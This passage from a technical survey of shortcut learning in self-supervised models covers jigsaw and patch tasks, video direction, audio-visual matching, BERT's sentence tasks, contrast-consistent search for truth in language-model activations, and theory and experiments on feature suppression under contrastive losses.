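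Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when some of the patches their network treated as similar had nothing in common except their position in the photograph. To check, they trained a separate network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Part of that gap comes from selecting the best images, so a fairer baseline is the error of 0.321 on the same test after they altered the colours.

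The alteration removes differences between green and magenta. With a colour written as amounts of red, green and blue, and $a=(-1,2,-1)$ as the direction from magenta to green, every pixel is multiplied by

$$B=I-\frac{a^\top a}{a a^\top}.$$

The colour projection turns pure green, $(0,1,0)$, into the grey $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and it also turns magenta grey. A cruder remedy keeps one colour channel at random and replaces the other two with noise. Doersch and colleagues tested the encoder on object detection, scored from 0 to 100 by how well a system finds and names the objects in photographs. A network without pretraining scored 39.8, compared with 45.7 after pretraining with the colour projection and 46.3 after pretraining with dropped channels. Pretraining on human labels gave 54.2. The cleaned-up task therefore taught the network something useful, but these scores don't show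 how much damage chromatic aberration would have done.

### Jigsaw puzzles

Noroozi and Favaro (2016) measured the harm done by shortcuts in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*. They cut a square from a photograph into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles into one of up to 1,000 fixed arrangements, and trained a network to identify the arrangement. Like the patch-position task, this was meant to teach the network what parts an object has and how they fit together.

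Noroozi and Favaro expected several shortcuts when they trained a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images. If every image appeared in only one arrangement, the network could learn to link each tile to a fixed place, so they made an average of 69 puzzles per image. They also found that a network that received all the tiles stacked together tended to match textures across tiles, so their final network processes each tile separately and combines the results only in its last layers.

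Three cues remained: edges that continue from tile to tile, similar brightness and contrast in neighbouring tiles, and chromatic aberration. Noroozi and Favaro put random gaps between tiles to counter the first and normalised each tile's pixel values separately to counter the second. For the third, they randomly shifted the colour channels by up to two pixels and included some greyscale training images. They then left out one precaution at a time.

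| Precaution left out | Accuracy on the puzzles (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 52.6 |
| Colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| Normalisation of each tile | 90 | 43.5 |
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |

Every shortcut raised puzzle accuracy and lowered the detection score, but the two changes were not proportional. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection by 4.9, while removing normalisation raised accuracy by only 2 points but lowered detection by 9.1.

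The rise in accuracy measures only the extra puzzles the network solves by using a cue. The harm probably depends more on how many puzzles it solves with the cue when it would otherwise have had to recognise parts. Brightness could replace part recognition in a large share of the puzzles while adding very few correct answers. A designer might reasonably ignore a 2-point rise in accuracy, but here that would have been the most harmful mistake.

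The table has only one score per condition, so the 1.5-point difference for colour shifts could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that jigsaw puzzles remove the need to deal with chromatic aberration.

Contrastive methods, joint-embedding prediction and masked-patch reconstruction have largely replaced patch-position and jigsaw tasks for training image encoders.

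### Playing a video backwards

Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, trained a network to classify whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. They hoped it would learn some physics, such as that water flows downwards, and how human actions usually unfold. They planned to reuse the network for recognising actions. Its input was optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame, so it did not receive colours or textures directly.

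On UCF101, a standard collection of short action videos, the network could tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards 98 per cent of the time. About 46 per cent of the videos had black borders. Compression leaves a faint pattern in these borders, which changes differently when the video runs in reverse. When Wei and colleagues set the border pixels to zero, accuracy dropped to 90 per cent.

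Camera movement was another cue. Wei and colleagues took the 1,000 test videos that the network classified most confidently, sorted the last-layer features into 20 clusters, and estimated the camera's movement in each video. Some clusters consisted mostly of shots in which the camera tilted down, and others of shots that zoomed in. Directors use some camera movements more often than their reverses, and a zoom-in played backwards looks like a zoom-out, so the movement can reveal whether a video is playing forwards or backwards. On the videos that software could stabilise well, removing the camera's motion cut accuracy from 88 to 75 per cent.

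Video compression turned out not to be a shortcut, though Wei and colleagues had suspected it might be. Most online video uses compression that predicts later frames from earlier ones, which might leave a trace of the original direction. The researchers collected 16,900 shots that had never been through such compression, then used H.264 to compress one copy of each forwards and another in reverse. If the trace mattered, a network trained on the forward copies should do very well on other forward copies and badly on reversed ones. Accuracy stayed between 58.1 and 59.1 per cent across all nine combinations of training and test versions (original, forward and reversed). The network was not very good at the task on this dataset, but a strong compression cue would still have affected these results.

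An accuracy of 75 per cent is still well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and some of that gap could come from cues that nobody has identified. There is evidence that physics contributes. When Wei and colleagues trained the network on simulated billiards, which has no camera operator or video editor, it correctly classified 85 per cent of 167 shots from real tournaments. Cleaning the data greatly reduced its size, however. Of about 1.7 million Flickr videos, only 147,000 were left after they removed borders and kept the shots they could stabilise.

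Researchers still ask models to tell whether a video is playing forward or backward, but now mostly because they care about the answer. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) tests models that handle both images and language on this task. Its clips come from a set of 360 that people had also judged. It leaves out back-and-forth motion, which people judged correctly only 61.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 to 85.1 per cent for other kinds of movement. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) introduces ArrowRL, a training method intended to make such models more sensitive to temporal direction. It reports that models without this training often relied on static details or language biases instead of the order of events. This is ordinary supervised shortcut learning, since the label itself matters.

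### Matching sound to picture

*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) trained a network to classify whether a single video frame and a short audio clip come from the same moment of the same video. For example, a frame showing a violin and a clip of violin music should be classified as a match. The paper claims that the "only way" to solve the task is to detect semantic concepts in both the picture and the sound.

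Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Objects that Sound*, repeated this claim in their introduction and then described a counterexample. To make a matching pair, they picked a random frame and took one second of audio centred on it. Their videos had 25 frames per second, so the midpoint of the audio always fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. The natural way to make a mismatched pair is to combine a frame from one video with a random second of audio from another, whose midpoint rarely falls on such a multiple. The network apparently learned to detect this difference, perhaps through traces of audio compression or resampling, so it could answer without using the picture.

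Taking the mismatched audio from multiples of 0.04 seconds as well removed the shortcut, and accuracy on the task fell from 87.6 to 81.9 per cent. Arandjelović and Zisserman also tested retrieval, in which the representation of a sound or picture is used to find related sounds or pictures. The network trained with the shortcut was consistently 1 to 2 per cent worse. That drop is small given that the cue had raised task accuracy by nearly six points, and it is much smaller than the drops in the jigsaw experiment. The cue was absent from some mismatched pairs' pictures, gave no help with sound content and could not settle every case, so the network still had some reason to learn about content such as violins.

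An earlier network trained on the same task avoided the problem by luck. Its training procedure randomly shifted the audio by up to a second for both kinds of pair, which hid the difference. Arandjelović and Zisserman warn that random shifts are not an option for tasks that need exact alignment, such as synchronising sound with video.

Arandjelović and Zisserman also found that accuracy could rise without better representations even when there was no sampling mistake. Giving the network 25 frames instead of one raised its accuracy from 81.9 to 84.7 per cent, and giving it one frame plus optical flow raised it to 84.9 per cent, but neither change improved retrieval. They suggest that the network could now match movement, such as fingers moving on a guitar, to changes in sound, so it needed to learn less about what a guitar is. Unlike the 0.04-second cue, this link between movement and sound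 exists in the world, and representing it would be useful for some purposes.

Contrastive losses with many candidate sounds have largely replaced the yes-or-no version of the task. These losses still need negatives, and the code that samples them can just as easily introduce a cue that distinguishes them from positives.

### Next sentence or another topic?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in masked words and, at the same time, to predict whether two stretches of text were consecutive. In the second task, called next-sentence prediction, half of the pairs were consecutive and the other half combined text from different documents. The task was meant to teach the model how sentences relate to each other, which matters for problems such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

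Developers of the later language models XLNet and RoBERTa found that next-sentence prediction had an unreliable effect and dropped it. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) suspected that the task was too easy. Two passages from different documents usually have different topics, so a network can reject the pair without checking whether the second passage follows from the first. The network also already learns about topic by filling in masked words.

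Lan and colleagues' replacement, sentence-order prediction, keeps the same positive examples but makes the negatives by swapping the two consecutive stretches of text. Both classes then contain the same text, so a network can't use topic to tell them apart. Lan and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks and tested each on both tasks.

| Sentence task in training | Accuracy on next sentence (%) | Accuracy on sentence order (%) | Average on later tasks |
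|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The network trained on next-sentence prediction scored 90.5 per cent on its own task but did no better on order than a network with no sentence task. The network trained on order scored 86.5 per cent on order (last row), so a network of this size can infer order from the text. It also reached 78.9 per cent on next-sentence prediction, although its training pairs never mixed documents, so the two tasks are related. What it had learned about coherence must have helped it notice when two stretches of text did not belong together.

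So a network of this kind can learn a skill that works for both tasks. Next-sentence training did not produce that skill, even though the network had nearly mastered its task. Comparing the two networks gives stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy, because changing a task always risks making it harder for unrelated reasons.

The table is less conclusive about what the shortcut was. Topic is the obvious candidate, but an author's style or a document's formatting would also distinguish documents regardless of order. The table also shows what the trained classifiers use, which may not be everything the encoders contain. A network trained only on masked words surely represents topic, yet it scored 52.4 per cent on next-sentence prediction, which suggests that no new probe was fitted for the test. The middle network could therefore contain some information about order that does not affect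 its answers.

The harder task raised the average score over five later tasks by only about one point. The gains were largest on tests that require combining sentences, at 2.8 points on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, and 1.7 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. Models trained with next-sentence prediction scored 0.8 points higher on judging the sentiment of single sentences. In every case, the models learned mostly from predicting masked words. Large language models today mostly learn by predicting the next word and use neither sentence task.

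### Looking for truth inside a language model

The latest of these disputes concerns contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't train an encoder. A language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, may contain information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed CCS to find this information without labels. CCS trains a small probe on the activations, using a rule that beliefs should obey instead of an auxiliary label.

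For each question, CCS builds one text $x^+$ that answers "Yes" and another text $x^-$ that answers "No". It records the activations for both. Next it normalises the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, because otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises, on average over the pairs,

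$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its denial don't add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence; without this term, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so a user has to decide that separately.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property $h$ of the question, such as whether it begins with a vowel, can satisfy both conditions. The loss therefore gives no support for the hope that few features in a language model other than knowledge would do so. Let the probe output $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The consistency term becomes $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$, and the confidence term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always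 zero. For "Are cats mammals?", which begins with a vowel, a probe that detects initial vowels outputs probabilities of 1 and 0, which are perfectly consistent and confident.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing $p$ by $1-p$ for both texts in each pair, on any set of questions, changes neither term of this loss. So any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any way, with the same loss. The problem resembles that of the rotated Gaussian sources, where the data were not enough to tell the right answer from a wrong one.

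The theorems concern what a probe could output in principle. They don't show that a linear probe on real activations can compute a given property, or that training would find a probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so their argument depends heavily on their experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on positive and negative film reviews. On ordinary prompts, CCS mostly recovered the sentiment. The paper then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering,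 two standard methods that ignore consistency, also picked out the added word instead of the sentiment.

It is odd at first that this works, because the added word is the same in both texts of a pair and should cancel when one compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Suppose that the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". The difference between the two texts of a pair then includes a part $D_w$ that depends on the added word $w$. CCS's normalisation subtracts the average of this part over all prompts, which leaves

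$$D_w-\tfrac12\,(D_{\text{banana}}+D_{\text{shed}})=\pm\tfrac12\,(D_{\text{banana}}-D_{\text{shed}}),$$

with a plus sign for bananas and a minus sign for sheds. A probe that reads this remainder satisfies the loss very well. The explanation depends on the model representing such combinations, for which Laurito and colleagues cite some earlier evidence.

Examples in a real dataset are unlikely to end with the word "banana", so Farquhar and colleagues tried a subtler distractor. They inserted a sentence in which a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result. The probes may not have represented an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out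 that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word in the answer.

In another test, Alice's view was only implicit. The prompt's examples showed her classifying texts correctly except for those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, though PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on three other models, where ordinary CCS stayed accurate. The banana result seems to hold across models, but this one may depend on the model.

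### Do further constraints rescue the method?

Researchers could require a probe to respect the logic of "and" and "or" as well as negation, since knowledge obeys all of these rules. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this extra structure could exclude trivial distractors, such as a random word at the end of the prompt. They doubt that it would exclude the beliefs of a simulated person, which would obey the same rules. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. For the same reason, they reject the suggestion that truth-like features will be so few that one could list them and pick the right one. This argument is about what models probably represent, and their experiments support it only indirectly.

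Laurito and colleagues instead clean the activations. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever distinguishes "Yes" from "No", and group the averages into clusters. Banana prompts and shed prompts end up in separate clusters. Normalising within each cluster then subtracts $D_w$, so the probe can no longer use it. On Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, this raised the accuracy of CCS on sentiment from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the sentiment was already readable from the activations. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge that it simulates.

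*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. Training with the confidence term alone lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. Training with the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 to 100 per cent for both terms together. Consistency is easy to achieve in a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and on these datasets truth happened to be one of them. This also explains the banana result, because the probe finds a distractor when the distractor varies more than the intended feature.

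Schouten and Bloem propose a relative measure of consistency, in which the sum of the two activations in a pair should vary little along the chosen direction compared with how much activations vary along it in general. They turn this into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values. The method is about as accurate as CCS.

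A comparison by Schouten and Bloem shows that the consistency condition can matter when truth is not the most prominent difference. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer word, PCA fell to between 51 and 56 per cent on three datasets where CCS and the new methods reached 92 per cent or more. At the answer word itself, CCS and PCA made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same agreement and took it as a sign that the consistency condition does little. Consistency did not help on every dataset, and CCS averaged 54 per cent on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another.

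The dispute has narrowed since 2023. Schouten and Bloem present CCS as a way to find whatever feature the pairs contrast, and they attribute its unreliable results to datasets whose pairs do not isolate a single feature. On their account, good results depend less on the loss and more on how the pairs are written. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, likewise notes that CCS still requires data with clear positive and negative cases. None of this work answers the objection about simulated beliefs with experiments.

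CCS remains in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in generated text, includes it as one of its detectors and uses labels only to decide which end of the scale means false. It trains the probe from several random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss. This protects against a failed run but not against a distractor that satisfies the loss as well as the truth does.

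## Why can a contrastive loss reach its minimum while ignoring a feature?

An encoder can minimise InfoNCE whether it fully represents a feature shared by the two members of every positive pair or carries no information about it. Similarly, contrast-consistent search can reach the same loss whether its probe detects true statements or the word "banana". Feature suppression can therefore occur even with ample data and training that runs to completion.

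### What suppression means

Robinson and colleagues call the latent variables $z_1,\dots,z_n$ features, such as colour and shape, and assume that they are independent. Take any set $S$ of these features, and let $\mu(\cdot\mid z_S)$ be the distribution of $f(x)$ when the features in $S$ have the values $z_S$ and all the others vary at random. The encoder suppresses $S$ if

$$\mu(\cdot\mid z_S)=\mu(\cdot\mid z'_S)\quad\text{for every pair of values } z_S,\,z'_S.$$

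It distinguishes $S$ if, for any two different values, the two distributions have no outputs in common.

If an encoder suppresses shape, its representations of cubes have the same distribution as its representations of spheres. The representation is then statistically independent of shape, so no probe can use it to predict shape better than guessing. An encoder that distinguishes shape puts cubes and spheres in separate regions. Most real encoders fall in between, and experimenters often use "suppression" more loosely to mean a large drop in probe accuracy.

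The definition applies to the output that enters the loss. In SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images, that output comes from a projection head, a small network that the designer discards after training. Probes usually take their input from the layer below the head, which can keep some of the information that the head removes.

### Two encoders with the same minimal loss

In SimCLR, a positive pair consists of two random alterations of one image, such as two crops. As the number of negatives $m$ grows, the InfoNCE loss minus $\log m$ approaches, apart from a constant,

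$$\mathcal L(f)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb E_{x^+}\log\mathbb E_{x^-}\exp\!\big(f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau\big).$$

The two terms correspond to the two conditions in Sobal and colleagues' argument about fixed backgrounds. The first term is zero when matching pairs have identical representations, and the second reaches its minimum when representations are spread evenly over the sphere.

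In Proposition 1, Robinson and colleagues assume that every feature $z_j$ is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Under this assumption, for any feature $j$, there is an encoder that suppresses $j$ and an encoder that distinguishes $j$, and both attain the minimum of $\mathcal L$.

The proof constructs an encoder $f_k$ for each feature $k$ that recovers the features from $x$ and outputs only $z_k$. The alterations do not change $z_k$, so both members of a positive pair get the same output and the first term is zero. The outputs are uniform on the sphere because $z_k$ is, so the second term is also at its minimum. Every $f_k$ is therefore optimal. The encoder $f_j$ distinguishes feature $j$, but any other $f_k$ suppresses it because $z_k$ is independent of $z_j$.

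The uniformity assumption ensures that a single feature can fill the whole output space. A colour with only ten possible values could not do this, because an encoder that represented only colour would have only ten outputs, and the second term would stay above its minimum. The assumption also makes each feature as large as the output space, so no continuous encoder can keep two of them in full. The proposition therefore proves that optimal encoders can lack a feature, but it doesn't establish which features a network will drop on real images, or whether it will drop any.

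### Lower loss with worse shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues looked for the effect in two artificial datasets. In Trifeature, each image has a shape, a colour and a texture. Each of these features has ten possible values, and all combinations are equally common. In STL-digits, nine copies of a handwritten digit cover a photograph of an object. The researchers trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with different settings, then used linear probes to read out each feature. For Trifeature they switched off SimCLR's usual colour changes, so colour was a reliable cue to the true match.

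Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss tended to represent colour and digits better, but they tended to represent shape, texture and photographed objects worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore have been a poor way to find one that recognises shapes.

The correlation is weaker evidence about what happens when a single encoder trains for longer, because the encoders were trained with different temperatures and negatives. Robinson and colleagues calculated all the losses at a temperature of 0.5, which gave an advantage to encoders trained at that temperature. High temperatures also favoured colour.

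Robinson and colleagues used the same encoders to test the effect of task difficulty. They made the task harder by lowering the temperature $\tau$ or by raising $\beta$, a parameter that makes the sampling favour negatives whose embeddings are already similar to that of $x$. With easy settings, probes predicted colour well but shape and texture badly, and harder settings improved shape and texture at the expense of colour. STL-digits showed the same trade-off between digits and objects, and in the easiest settings the probe for objects did worse after training than before it. Robinson and colleagues ran each STL-digits setting only once, and colour accuracy on Trifeature fluctuated a lot during training, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

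A rough calculation, again the author's own, suggests why temperature matters so much. With SimCLR's batches of 512 images, each image has 1,022 negatives, and guessing gives a loss of 6.93 nats. The calculation compares an encoder that represents all three features with one that represents only colour and places its ten outputs as far apart as possible.

| Temperature | Loss with colour alone | Loss with all three features | Share of the reduction that colour provides |
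|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.31 | 4.96 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 4.63 | 0.58 | 36% |

At the higher temperature, similarities between −1 and 1 produce only small differences in score, so even a perfect encoder can't lower the loss much, and encoding colour achieves most of the possible reduction. At the lower temperature, encoding shape and texture as well can lower the loss by another four nats. This explains why hard settings helped the encoder learn shape and texture, but not why it got worse at colour.

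### Why harder pairs suppress the easy feature

Robinson and colleagues give one explanation in their Proposition 2. If the positive pair and all its negatives have the same values of the features in $S$ within each comparison, then under the same uniformity assumption, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses $S$. These values may change between comparisons. For example, one comparison might contain only cubes and the next only spheres.

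We can see why by splitting the loss by the value of $z_S$. For cubes, the second term is lowest when their representations spread evenly over the whole hypersphere, and the same is true for spheres. An encoder that minimises both parts therefore has the same distribution of outputs for each shape, which is the definition of suppression.

This result is stronger than the argument about MEG sessions, where separate classifiers removed the reward for representing a sensor offset but did not penalise it. Under InfoNCE, keeping cubes in their own region would crowd them together and make them harder to tell apart. By the same reasoning, negatives from within one video should remove a fixed background from the representation, at least in the idealised limit.

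Hard negatives come close to meeting the condition in the proposition. The negatives that an encoder embeds closest to $x$ mostly share the features it already uses. If it relies on colour, a red object's hard negatives will mostly be red, so training on them encourages the encoder to use shape and texture but also to give up colour. They don't fully meet the condition because raising $\beta$ makes shared colours more common but not universal.

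### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted to add features without losing the ones already learned. Their method, implicit feature modification (IFM), alters the representations of the candidates instead of the images. For each comparison, it moves every candidate's representation by up to a distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss most. The gradient gives this direction exactly. The true match moves away from $f(x)$ and each negative moves towards it, and because $f(x)$ has length one, each similarity changes by exactly $\varepsilon$. Writing $s^+=f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ and $s_i^-=f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$, the loss becomes

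$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{\exp((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp((s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau)}.$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which adds no noticeable computation. The altered candidates are meant to differ less in the features the encoder already uses, so that it has to find others, and the ordinary loss is meant to preserve the old ones.

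On Trifeature, IFM improved the average readout of all three features at each of the three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly and did not harm digit recognition. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, probe accuracy rose only from 80.4 to at most 81.1 per cent, averaged over five runs. The largest gain was on lung scans, where the share of variance explained in a measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Improvements on the other medical outcomes were smaller, and not all were statistically significant.

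The formula suggests a reason to expect modest gains. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-\varepsilon/\tau)$ shows that $\ell_\varepsilon$ is the ordinary loss with every negative term multiplied by $\exp(2\varepsilon/\tau)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 at 0.05. With infinitely many negatives, the factor only adds the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$ to the loss and leaves the minimisers unchanged, so Proposition 1 still applies. Any benefit of IFM must therefore come from using finitely many negatives or from the path training takes.

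### How many shared bits are enough?

Colour and texture are hard to measure in bits. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, avoided this problem by adding random numbers to images. They drew an integer for each image, wrote it in binary, and added each digit as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations changed the picture but not these channels, so both members of a positive pair had the same number.

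On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a probe's accuracy at recognising the digit dropped quickly after "a few bits" were added. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. The amount of information needed is even smaller than this, because some images received the same integer. The effect also appeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not prevent it. In preliminary tests, BYOL, a method without explicit negatives, had the same problem.

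A variational autoencoder was much less affected. It has to reconstruct the picture as well as the extra channels, so leaving out the digit raises its loss no matter how well it represents the random number.

Part of the explanation is a ceiling on what InfoNCE can reward. With $N$ candidates in all, the bound on mutual information that InfoNCE maximises takes the form

$$I\big(f(x);f(x^+)\big)\ \ge\ \log N-\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}.$$

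The loss is never negative, so the bound can't exceed $\log N$, even if the two views share far more information. With 512 candidates, the maximum is 6.24 nats, or nine bits. Once an encoder can reliably pick the correct candidate out of 512, learning more features cannot lower the loss.

A few random bits can bring the loss close to zero. If a classifier reads them perfectly, it only has to rule out the negatives that happen to have the same bits as the positive. With 512 candidates, the expected loss is 2.81 nats for five random bits, 0.31 for ten and 0.01 for fifteen. To keep the expected loss as high with fifteen bits as with five, the designer would need about half a million candidates.

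Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a separate experiment, training with only the part of the loss that spreads representations out, on images containing nothing but random bits. The loss levelled off after a few bits, and each additional bit needed roughly twice the batch size, the same kind of exponential growth as in the density chasm. They point out that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images.

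Temperature further limits how far the loss can fall. Similarities cannot exceed one, so the loss can fall at most about $1/\tau$ nats below its value for guessing, however many candidates there are. At a temperature of 0.2, this is about seven bits. A lower temperature raises the limit, so the model should have more to gain from encoding the picture as well. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the temperature slightly reduced the damage from random bits, although it also lowered accuracy without them.

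The ceiling can explain why an encoder stops gaining from the picture once it has ten or fifteen random bits, but not why it learns the bits instead of the picture, which could also have identified the match.

### Why training finds the easier feature

Chen and colleagues also trained encoders on images with two handwritten digits on one canvas. The first was always 20 pixels wide, while the second ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives a probe's accuracy on the first digit.

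| Width of second digit | Supervised training (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

An untrained network reached about 17 per cent. SimCLR's accuracy on the second digit stayed above 97 per cent throughout. Supervised training kept both digits because predicting the labels required both.

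The large digit's shape and handwriting are probably almost enough to pick out a positive pair, even when that digit is only 40 pixels wide. Yet at that size the encoder learned both digits. So even if the loss allowed the encoder to ignore the small digit, training did not lead it to do so until one digit was much more prominent than the other.

Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them. It fits the colour results on Trifeature, since a probe could already decode colour accurately from an untrained encoder. But what counts as simple depends on the network and the optimiser, and the word can easily be applied to whatever the network happened to learn.

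Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, give it a precise meaning in a small model. An earlier explanation, which they cite, was that training gets stuck in a local minimum. They instead ask which of the global minimisers training will find. Their encoder is linear, $f(x)=Wx+b$, with $p$ outputs, and they replace InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss,

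$$-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Each example has a class, a subclass and one irrelevant feature, plus noise. In their illustration, the class is dog or cat, the subclass is fluffy or not, and an irrelevant feature is whether the background is grass or forest. There are $K$ features in total, each with its own direction in the input and its own strength $\phi_k$. Every example has the first two features but only one of the $K-2$ irrelevant ones, so the variances along the feature directions are

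$$\phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}.$$

Their first theorem on suppression covers encoders with $p \le K$ outputs. It applies when the class variance $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest values in a list of the $K$ variances and the number 1, which corresponds to the constant $b$. With high probability, some global minimiser of the loss then responds to the class, but the one with the smallest weights does not respond to it at all.

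Suppose that $K=3$ and $p=3$, with variances of 0.64 for dog or cat, 1 for fluffiness and 0.81 for the background, so the list is 1, 0.64, 1, 0.81. The smallest-weight solution keeps the constant, fluffiness and the background, but loses the difference between dogs and cats. With four outputs, it could keep all four. This resembles the earlier case of an encoder with too few outputs for its sources, except that some minimisers here do respond to the class. In a related theorem on supervised contrastive learning, Xue and colleagues attribute this freedom to the high dimension of the input, which leaves some directions of $W$ undetermined by the training data.

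A second theorem describes a case in which the smallest-weight minimiser ignores the class, however many outputs the encoder has. This happens when there are so many irrelevant features that nearly every training example has one to itself, and the random alterations disturb the class slightly but leave the irrelevant feature intact. The remedy is to choose alterations that disrupt the irrelevant feature, such as colour changes when every picture has its own coloured background.

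Both theorems assume that training finds the solution with the smallest weights. Xue and colleagues conjecture this but do not prove it, and researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent favours in such problems. Their simulations with the linear model support the conjecture. The weights for the class shrank once an irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class variance, and when the two variances were equal, different runs learned different features.

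Xue and colleagues repeated the random-bits experiment on MNIST with neural-network encoders of different widths. More bits made suppression worse and wider embeddings reduced it, except with 15 bits, where width did not solve the problem. The 15-bit case is close to the serial-number case. They also added one random bit to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photograph, and probe accuracy rose from 11.7 per cent with the narrowest network to 38.5 per cent with the widest. But they widened the whole network along with its output, which would probably raise accuracy even without the random bit, so the MNIST experiment is better evidence for the theorem.

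A network can also learn a feature and lose it later. Xue and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss that used only 20 broad categories. A probe for the 100 finer categories improved for about 200 passes through the data and then got worse, while accuracy on the broad categories never fell. They prove that some minimisers of this loss still separate the finer categories on new data, but the minimiser with the smallest weights does not. The dinosaur in the MotionJEPA experiment disappeared in a similar way. Simplicity bias can therefore affect how long a feature lasts as well as how soon the network learns it, and stopping training earlier may sometimes preserve more features.

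When some labels are available, adding the supervised contrastive loss to the unsupervised one can help. On MNIST with random bits, this raised digit accuracy from 61.2 to 79.4 per cent. However, the result no longer shows what self-supervised learning can do alone.

### Images with captions

Many image-text models learn by matching pictures to captions with a contrastive loss. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an artificial shortcut would affect such models. They gave every picture a number unrelated to the scene, pasted it across the top as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each caption.

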